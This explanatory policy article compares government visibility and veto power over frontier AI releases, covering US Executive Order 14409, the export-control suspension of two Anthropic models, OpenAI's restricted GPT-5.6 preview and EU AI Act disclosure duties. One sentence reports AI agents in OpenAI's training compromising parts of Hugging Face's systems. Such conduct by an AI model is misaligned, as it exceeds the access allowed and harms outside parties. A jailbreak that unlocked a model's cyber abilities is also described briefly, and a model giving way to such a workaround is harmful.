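# Government visibility into frontier AI release decisions without a veto over them

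## What it means to inform a government without asking its permission

A government has visibility into a frontier AI release when officials know, before the release, about the developer's plan to release a powerful AI model and the evidence behind that plan. A veto is a legal power to forbid the release, delay it or set conditions on it. A government can have visibility without a veto, and many people want officials to know about releases in advance but not to decide on them. The difference became a practical dispute in 2026, when the United States set up a voluntary framework for early access to new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the framework as a "de facto" licensing system.

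A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and serve many different applications. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides what happens to it afterwards.

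### The stages of a release, and which of them a developer can undo

Developers usually release a model in several steps. A developer usually begins by using the model inside the company, then gives it to a few selected partners, then sells access through an interface that lets customers' software send it requests. The general public may get access next, typically through a chat application. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, for anyone to download. Moving from selected users to the public in steps is called a staged release. An early case was OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the company published four sizes of the model over nine months while it and outside partners studied the possible harms.

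A developer can withdraw a model as long as it runs on computers the developer controls. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) therefore recommends starting with a small group of customers on a hosted interface, where the provider can update or shut down every copy with little disruption. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls publishing a model's weights "one-directional", because a developer can release them later but nobody can withdraw them once they are out. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards by training it further, and the developer can't see them do it. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open models, co-wrote that framework, so the point does not come only from opponents of open models.

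Sharing weights with a limited group falls between these cases. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says authorities might still be able to stop further spread at that point, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. A leak can also cut a staged release short. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted launch.

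Users keep what they have already obtained from a hosted model after the developer switches it off. If a customer spends a week using the model to find flaws in a bank's software, for example, the customer still has the findings. Internal use of a model can also affect outsiders. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between May and July 2026. Officials would not have learned of this from a duty to announce public releases, which is one reason why Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants greater visibility into models that companies run only for themselves.

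### Substance, timing and recipients

A release decision covers substance (whether to release the model at all, and with what safeguards), timing, and recipients (the people and organisations who get access). An official may gain control of one of these without controlling the others. The US government controlled the recipients when it ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign access to two of its models. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the government later lifted the order. A law that forbids release in the first month after a notice controls the timing, and a rule that a model must refuse to write malicious software controls part of the substance.

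An official who controls one part of a release decision can come to control the rest. An indefinite delay amounts to a refusal, and so does an empty list of permitted recipients. Even a short delay can be expensive if a competitor may overtake the product within months, so an official who controls the date has bargaining power, and the developer may accept an unwanted safeguard to launch on time. Much therefore depends on whether the official's control was limited in advance.

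### From notice to approval

The roles that a government can take before a release form a range. The table sets them out in order of legal strength.

| Role | What officials do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Receive a message about a decision or plan | The whole decision |
| Access for testing | Use the unreleased model and form their own view of it | The whole decision, now with officials' findings to consider |
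| Comment | Give the developer their opinion | The freedom to ignore it |
| Request | Ask for something specific, such as a later date or fewer customers | The legal right to refuse |
| Waiting period | Prepare during a fixed time between the notice and the earliest lawful release | Everything except an earlier date |
| Conditions | Set terms that the release must meet | The choice between accepting the terms and not releasing |
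| Approval | Grant or refuse permission | The choice of whether to apply |

Notice, access and comment give officials only visibility, while the power to impose conditions or require approval gives them a veto. A waiting period also limits developers, but the legislature imposes it on all of them equally, and it gives no official a veto as long as no official can lengthen it. China is at the approval end of this range, since a provider there needs official approval before offering a generative AI service to the public.

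A request is legally weaker than a waiting period because the developer may refuse. In practice, though, it can be the strongest item in the table, because an official can ask for anything, including that the model never be released. If refusing would harm the developer too much, the official has a de facto veto, which has the effect of a veto without the legal power. Lawyers call this kind of informal pressure jawboning.

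The label on a requirement is a poor guide to whether it gives the government a veto. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades governments on their capacity to control AI, counts "approval, licensing or filing" requirements under a single indicator. But a filing is a notice if the government only receives it, and an approval if the government must accept it before the product can launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a more useful distinction between the ability to check and the authority to stop. They think a power to warn, audit or recommend falls short of control, and they want more than that. People who favour visibility without a veto want the government to have the ability to check but not the authority to stop.

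Some proposals treat weaker government roles as steps towards stronger ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with a duty to notify the government of large training runs, suggests that this could evolve into a required risk assessment, and adds that it "could even take the form of preapproval" in time. The proposal concerns training rather than release, but its proponents would welcome the same move from notification to approval that opponents of a veto fear.

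### Why officials want to know in advance

The most concrete reason to inform a government before release is to allow time to repair software. A model that finds security flaws can help attackers or defenders, so it matters a good deal who has it first. *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* (Ticong, 2026), relaying the New York Times, traces the American debate to Mythos, which Anthropic declined to release publicly because it considered the model too capable of identifying vulnerabilities. Officials worried about such a model in the wrong hands and also wanted to use it to find weaknesses in government systems before adversaries did. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), accordingly directed several departments to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for flaws,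 confirm them and distribute the patches. Notice alone does little for this work, because defenders need the model itself, or at least a list of the flaws it found, some weeks before release.

Warning of dangerous capabilities is a broader and older aim. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for "regulatory visibility" through voluntary disclosure, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers, and noted that most of what governments then knew about AI models came from private groups. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued that nobody can respond to new risks without current information about the systems that cause them. In Barnett's worst case, a developer trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of halting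 AI development, so he sees visibility as a first step. His argument for it also applies to a government that would only warn hospitals and power companies. He concedes that test results translate poorly into levels of risk, so an agency may have the evidence and still not know how alarmed to be.

Legislators can use the information too. After California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he asked Bommasani and colleagues for advice. They found that the industry had no settled norms of transparency, and they argued that more disclosure would let future policymakers decide on better evidence. Timing matters least for this purpose. A legislature considering a bill next year learns nearly as much from a report that arrives a month after the release as from one that arrives a month before. Informed lawmaking therefore cannot by itself justify advance notice, which has to be justified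 by patching and warning.

### Why many would withhold a veto

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) shows how the two positions are compatible. It recommends, as one of several safeguards, that developers give models to the government for national-security testing before deployment, but it argues at length against a central government regulator of AI.

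Part of Ball's argument is about lobbying. AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors, media companies and other well-organised groups. An agency that can hold up a model gives all of them one place to apply pressure. They can ask it for something short of a ban, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review whatever the model produces in their field. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. An agency that is only notified of a release gives these groups much less to lobby for, because it has nothing to grant or refuse.

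The libertarian Cato Institute's commentary *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* focuses mainly on the risks of political favouritism and control of speech. It objects that the US executive can already keep a model off the market without published reasons, fixed criteria or a route of appeal. A president could use that power against a company for being uncooperative, or because its model seemed "too woke". The danger is greater before a release than after it, because the public cannot judge the decision without seeing the model. These objections are weaker against a veto defined by statute, which could require criteria, written reasons and an appeal. CNA reports that Anthropic has proposed making officials ask a court before they can block a model.

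Delay also worries people inside government. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft of the June order required a 90-day review before release, and that President Trump rejected it because he feared it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". How much a 90-day delay would hurt the country is hard to estimate and depends on how close its rivals are, but the harm to an individual developer is easier to see.

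The last objection is that officials may not know enough to decide well. Ball points to the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has worked with outdated computer systems and too little money despite bipartisan support. He is more cautious about staffing and grants that the British and American AI safety institutes hired able people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) goes further and claims that the Trump administration does not seem to know what a company must do to satisfy it, though this is a critic's reading of events that were then only weeks old. But the damage a weak agency does depends on whether developers need its approval. If it only receives notices, it will overlook some of them, and developers will go ahead as they would have anyway. If its approval is required, developers may not release any model whose file the agency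 cannot get to.

Visibility has drawbacks too. Test results and unreleased models are commercially valuable and attractive to spies, and Ball notes that companies share less with an authority that might use the information against them. A veto makes them more reluctant to share, since anything a developer tells the agency could become grounds for refusal, so an agency without one may well learn more.

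### A release planned for day 30

Suppose a developer tells an agency on day 0 that it plans to release a new model to all paying customers on day 30. The notice includes the developer's own test results, which show that the model can break into software that many hospitals use to dispense medicine. The software's maker needs 40 days to fix it everywhere.

Under a rule of notice only, the agency can alert the hospitals and the maker at once so that repairs begin. It can also tell the developer what it thinks and ask for ten more days, or ask the developer to make the model refuse requests about this program. The developer may decline these requests. It may also release the model before the planned thirty days are up. If a competitor launches on day 8, the developer may follow on day 9, with 31 days of repairs still to come.

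If the rule adds a 30-day waiting period, the agency can count on that time, and the maker will have done three quarters of the work before anybody can lawfully release the model. On day 30 the developer may release it, whether the agency has praised the model, objected to it or failed to reply. Rules of this kind need a default like this one for when the authority does not answer in time. A release on day 30 would leave the hospitals exposed for ten days. The agency can ask the developer to wait those ten days, or it can advise the hospitals to take the program offline and dispense by hand.

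Under approval, day 30 has no legal meaning. The agency may approve release on day 5, hold the model until day 40, give only hospital security teams access until then, or require a safeguard first. A delay until day 40 gives the hospitals ten days of protection that neither of the other rules would have secured. But if the agency does not reply, the developer must wait indefinitely. The agency can also use the same power for reasons unrelated to hospitals.

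Suppose that, under the notice-only rule, a senior official telephones the developer's chief executive on day 20 and asks the company to hold the model until the agency is satisfied. The agency has no more legal power than it had on day 0, but the company sells software to the government and needs export permissions from another department, so it agrees to wait. No one has told it how long the wait will last or what would satisfy the agency. The developer is now waiting for permission, even though the law still requires only notice.

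## The American voluntary framework and the restricted releases of 2026

The voluntary framework that the United States adopted in 2026 is formally weaker than any of the three rules in the hospital example. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to show their most capable models to the government early, but does not even require them to send a notice. Yet in late June, two leading American developers each limited a new model to organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic was under a legal order from the Commerce Department, while OpenAI acted at the request of officials.

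### The text of Executive Order 14409

An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not by itself bind private companies. Section 3 of this order gave the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a way to identify models with dangerous cyber capabilities and a framework for seeing them early.

The departments had to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' abilities in cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, whose testing body CAISI already had agreements with developers, advises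 on the section as a whole, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about the threshold.

Because the tests are secret, a developer cannot tell from the order whether a model will count as covered. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a company that wants to be sure has to ask them.

Section 3(b) describes what developers would be able to do under the framework:

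- ask the government to determine whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Many summaries instead describe it as a period before public release. Suppose a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 March and plans to give it to trusted partners on 31 March. The order sets no date or time limit for the public release, so that release could come on 1 April or in the autumn. The wait between the two releases may affect the developer's revenue more than the 30 days do, because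 only a handful of customers have the model during that time.

The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials two days would still comply with the order's text. Release is lawful throughout that time, which means it is not a waiting period. The order has no provision for cases where officials want more time, dislike what they find, or disagree with the developer about a partner.

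The joint selection of partners goes further than the rest of the framework because it gives officials a part in deciding who receives the model. The public reason for involving them is that a developer choosing partners alone might well start with its largest customers, while Section 2 of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The arrangement remains cooperative as long as the developer can withdraw from it.

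In section 3(c), the White House stated that nothing in section 3 should be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of new models. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but it can still use a power that Congress has given it elsewhere. Section 5 expressly leaves every department's legal authority unchanged. It also denies anyone a right enforceable in court under the order, so a developer that believed officials had turned the framework into a licensing requirement could not sue under section 3(c).

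Analysts working for Congress worried more that the framework would be too weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 9 July, lists three ways it could miss a dangerous model: a major developer declines to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. It also mentions drawbacks to taking part, since officials may ask probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and the federal systems that hold the answers become a target for attackers. On that date "covered frontier model" was still undefined, so the June restrictions all came before the framework they are often blamed on.

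### The signing postponed in May

The administration had considered going much further. About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that officials were weighing an executive order that would require developers to get approval before deploying a model. By late May the White House had a milder order ready, but it abruptly postponed the signing after inviting leading AI executives, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

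The signed order is nearly identical to a leaked draft that Politico published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences, both in the part on early access. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a covered model before its release to other trusted partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the departments must consult.

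BGR read the 90 days as an upper limit on access, which is milder than the required 90-day review that The Next Web described. The difference might have been small in practice for a company under pressure to cooperate.

### Spring: opposition to wider access to Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview had started the debate. Anthropic said in April that the model could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company shared the model with about 50 organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

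When Anthropic planned to add some 70 organisations, the White House said it opposed the expansion. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, officials had concerns about national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the existing users and the government. The doubt about computing power is a large customer's worry that new customers will slow its service, and it has little to do with the danger of the model.

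The White House cited no order or statute that would have let it stop the expansion, and Anthropic did not say at the time whether it would contest the administration's authority. In the terms of the earlier table, this was a request, made publicly, about who should receive a model. When Anthropic launched the successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, it offered the model to users who already had Mythos Preview, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. This is consistent with compliance but does not prove it, since a company short of computing power might have done the same without pressure.

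### 12 June: the export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June, a week after the president signed the order. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 has fewer of these safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks.

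In the weeks before the release, Anthropic worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. US officials therefore had advance notice and access, much as envisaged in section 3(b).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, he forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence from his department, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply and that the United States had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI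 models.

The rule applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including users in the United States. Anthropic did not sue the government, but Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the loss of access.

Anthropic objected publicly in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government had not explained the security concern in its letter and had given only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that almost no developer could release anything if regulators recalled every model with a flaw of that kind. But it repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is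 transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The evidence behind the directive came from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Accounts conflict on how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. The administration also said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the matter.

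Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. The company repeated the exercise with other models and found that weaker ones, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was testing a claim against itself, but its tests are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government has published nothing comparable. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, CAISI took a more favourable view of the model than its parent department did.

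### 26 and 30 June: how the restrictions ended

Talks continued daily for two weeks. Officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to people familiar with the discussions cited by Fortune (2026). Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction.

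Lutnick relented in two steps. On 26 June he wrote to Brown that appropriate safeguards were now in place for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply its own foreign employees or the organisations listed in an annex to the letter. For the next few days, that list determined who could use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Fable 5 stayed under the restrictions.

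On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

In the meantime, Anthropic changed the product, working with the government to train a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) to catch the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government had therefore affected all three parts of the release decision: timing, recipients and substance.

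Anthropic and the government describe the company's promises differently. In its post, Anthropic promised that before a broad release it would give government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power and staff for joint work, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. These promises give officials more visibility but no right to approve anything. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, however, records a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He did not explain what working together on releases would involve. It could mean that Anthropic tells officials its plans, which would add nothing to the company's list, or that the two agree on dates or customers, which would come close to approval.

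Anthropic's announcement of 30 June contains a hint of the stronger meaning. The legal restriction ended that day, so the company no longer needed a licence to extend Mythos 5 to the remaining American and foreign partners in Glasswing, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on doing so.

### 26 June to 9 July: the limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, including in meetings its chief executive, Sam Altman, held at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages. It did not expect to need government approval for each customer or to be limited to about 20 partners at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

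Altman told his staff on 24 June that the release would begin with a small group of partners at the federal government's request. According to The Information, he wrote in a memo the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The preview opened on 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5. Altman called it "bad news" on social media and said that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

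Accounts differ on what officials did with the list of customers. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI announced a group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which on its own would be notice. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe a process in which OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback, which would be comment. But they also write that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model, and Altman's memo describes the government approving them one by one. The memo deserves more weight than the blog post because Altman was explaining to employees what they would have to do, whereas the company had good reason to be diplomatic in public. Still, the memo is Altman's description, and the government has published none of its own messages to the company.

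Neither OpenAI nor the administration cited any law requiring the company to comply, and OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, had not reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety rules. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI added that such tests cannot cover every way people might combine a model with other tools.

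OpenAI accepted the request and criticised it in the same announcement. It said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders who needed them. OpenAI had a large financial interest in access to GPT-5.6, but its point about defenders is harder to dismiss, because the executive order was meant to get capable models to hospitals, banks and utilities early, and a list of about 20 companies leaves out almost all of them. OpenAI said it was taking this "short-term step" as the strongest path to a broader release within weeks, and it hoped for a "repeatable process" once the framework was finished.

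CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The government had said it supported a broad launch unless the extra testing raised concerns. On 7 July a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI announced that night that it would release all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

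### "No such permission is required or granted"

In a statement added to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, a White House official denied that the government had approved the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Testing and meetings with government experts were voluntary. The official cited the June order and its disclaimer about licensing and preclearance.

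*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues the opposite. The think tank grants that no single step created a licensing regime but says that together the steps did. In its view, the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access, without explicit authority from Congress. It sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, its main rival, and the think tank is certain that OpenAI had taken note of them.

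These two accounts partly concern different things. The official was talking about legal permission, and the think tank about what a developer can do in practice. A de facto veto needs no legal power, so both could be right.

The official's statement is wrong, though, as a description of 2026 in general. From 12 June to 30 June, Anthropic needed permission, in the form of an export licence, to give its models to any foreigner. The wording of the order's disclaimer did not rule out such a requirement. The statement is more plausible for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI broke no law by launching and apparently would have broken none by launching earlier. But it is hard to reconcile with customer-by-customer approval, unless OpenAI could have ignored a refusal.

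The think tank's case is strongest on the sequence of events and weakest on motive. OpenAI may have feared export controls, wanted goodwill while officials were still writing a framework that would govern its later models, or thought a two-week delay too minor to fight over. Its stated reason, that a limited preview was the strongest path to broad availability, fits any of these motives. But it also implies that refusing would have made broad availability slower or less certain, and so that OpenAI was not entirely free to choose the date.

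Other observers reached similar conclusions. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said the country had had an informal licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. HSF Kramer, which advises companies and has no obvious political stake, told clients that although the framework might be voluntary on its face, the threat of sudden export controls made it risky not to take part.

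The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family has invested go ahead. These dangers are hypothetical so far, and the Center offers no evidence that anything like them has happened, but it argues that outsiders would have no way of finding out.

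The paper recommends that Congress consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic's position is close to this. Both oppose an improvised veto but would accept one defined by legislators, unlike people who want officials to have only visibility into release decisions.

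### The framework of August, finished and unpublished

The framework was supposed to clear up some of this. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the open questions: how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model, and whether the process was truly voluntary. In August an official said the document was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

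The administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Several senators wrote to ask for details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it as of 10 September.

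The cyber tests are kept secret for good reason, since a published list would help developers train for them and could show attackers what American officials fear most. The order itself makes the benchmarking process classified. But officials could publish how long a review may last, what a developer may do if it hears nothing, and who settles a disagreement over partners, without revealing anything about the tests. The order does not address these points, which determine whether the government has only visibility or also a veto. While the framework stays secret, nobody outside can check whether the government is following it.

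The secrecy also affects developers unequally. By September a coalition of groups from left and right was calling for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the companies that had read it were the big ones. The White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A large company that knows the rules can plan its launch around them, while a smaller one has to guess or ask officials, and asking brings it into the process it was trying to understand. Guessing is even riskier for developers that publish weights, because they cannot undo a release.

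### The White House Accord and its first deadlines

The administration's next agreement with the industry was an accord on what the White House called "super intelligence", which Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that its commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation.

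Members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The White House's list of participants had SpaceX in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the resulting deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce how it will introduce internal controls, including checks that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

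These reported terms concern how a company supervises itself. They could matter for models that a developer runs only internally. But they include no notice to the government before a release, no access for government testers, no waiting period and no role for officials in choosing customers. An external auditor will learn a good deal about a model's safety, but the reported terms don't require the auditor to share this with the government.

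## What developers must by law tell the authorities, and when

European and American lawmakers already require developers to disclose much that the White House accord leaves out. But officials usually get the details of a model's dangers on or after the day of its release. Before then, they often learn little more than that the model exists. The table lists the main duties. The European Commission is the executive body of the European Union (EU), and its AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

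| Duty | Trigger | What the developer hands over | Deadline | Recipient, and what it may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification of a model with systemic risk | The model meets the capability threshold, or the developer learns that it will | Proof that the model meets the threshold, and any argument for an exception | Two weeks after the trigger, whatever the release date | The Commission may reject the argument, list the model and use its enforcement powers |
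| EU Model Report, for developers that signed the Code of Practice | Placing a model on the EU market | Test results, safeguards and reasons for going ahead | By the release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first | The AI Office may ask for more; the Commission may test or restrict the model |
| EU incident report under the Code | A serious incident involving the model | What happened, the harm and the response | Two to 15 days after the developer learns of the model's involvement | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities; the Commission has the same powers |
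| California SB 53, transparency report | Deployment of a new frontier model | A public description of the model | By deployment | Everyone may read it; the duty gives officials no power to hold the model |
| California SB 53, private reports | Internal use; critical safety incidents | Summaries of catastrophic risk; incident reports | Quarterly for summaries; 15 days or 24 hours for incidents | State officials may follow up, but approve nothing |
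| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk | Quarterly | State officials receive them in confidence |
| US Executive Order 14110, now revoked | Training a model above a computing threshold, or planning to | Training plans, security measures and test results | Ongoing | The federal government could study them, but the reporting rule gave it no say over release |

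### Europe hears of the model early and of its dangers late

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious harm on a large scale across the Union. The main condition is that the model has high-impact capabilities. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have these if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*, an online edition of the law as of 27 July 2026.

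A developer can know this long before launch because companies reserve computing power for a large training run in advance. *Recital 112*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives this as the reason for the early deadline.

In a notice sent before training ends, the developer can report how much computing power it will use, but not whether the model will be able to break into hospital software, because nobody has tested the finished model. Article 52 requires only the information that shows the model meets the condition, which doesn't include a release date. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties still apply, but the developer can release the model anyway.

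The test results come later, in a document called the Model Report. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer promises when it signs the Code, a voluntary way to show that it meets the Act's safety duties. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Those that haven't must show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

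The developer must explain in detail in the Model Report why it considers the risks acceptable, and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also supply all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. These samples let the AI Office judge whether a score means what the developer claims.

The developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the EU market. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may provide the full version up to 15 business days later, provided it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

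Suppose a developer realises on 4 January 2027 that a planned model will meet the threshold, and intends to launch it in Europe on 1 July. It must notify the Commission by 18 January. If this is its first such model, the Code requires it to settle its general safety framework by 15 February and show it to the AI Office within another five business days. The office will therefore know how the company handles risk more than four months before launch, but it may not see the results for this model until 1 July, and the full report could come as late as 22 July. If the model can break into the hospital dispensing software from the earlier example, the office might learn of it on launch day, with 40 days of repairs still to do. The deadline depends on the European launch, so American customers may already have been using the model for weeks.

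Two of the Code's requirements are relevant to informal vetoes. The framework must describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence a decision to proceed, and the Model Report must state whether such input informed the decision on that model. A developer that delayed a launch because the US government asked it to would therefore have to tell the AI Office when it released the model in Europe. The public might still not find out, because signatories publish only summaries, and only if these help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

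### The Commission's power to restrict a model

European developers do not need the Commission's approval to launch. Under the Code, a developer promises to proceed only if it has itself determined that the risks are acceptable. The developer can go ahead even if the AI Office never replies to a notification or a Model Report.

The Commission can act afterwards, however. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, though developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models into line if they were on the market before August 2025. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, and each request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the documents are not enough. The Commission can ask for access through a software interface or for the source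 code. An implementing regulation lets it specify how fast the connection must be, so a developer can't satisfy the request with a connection too slow for testing.

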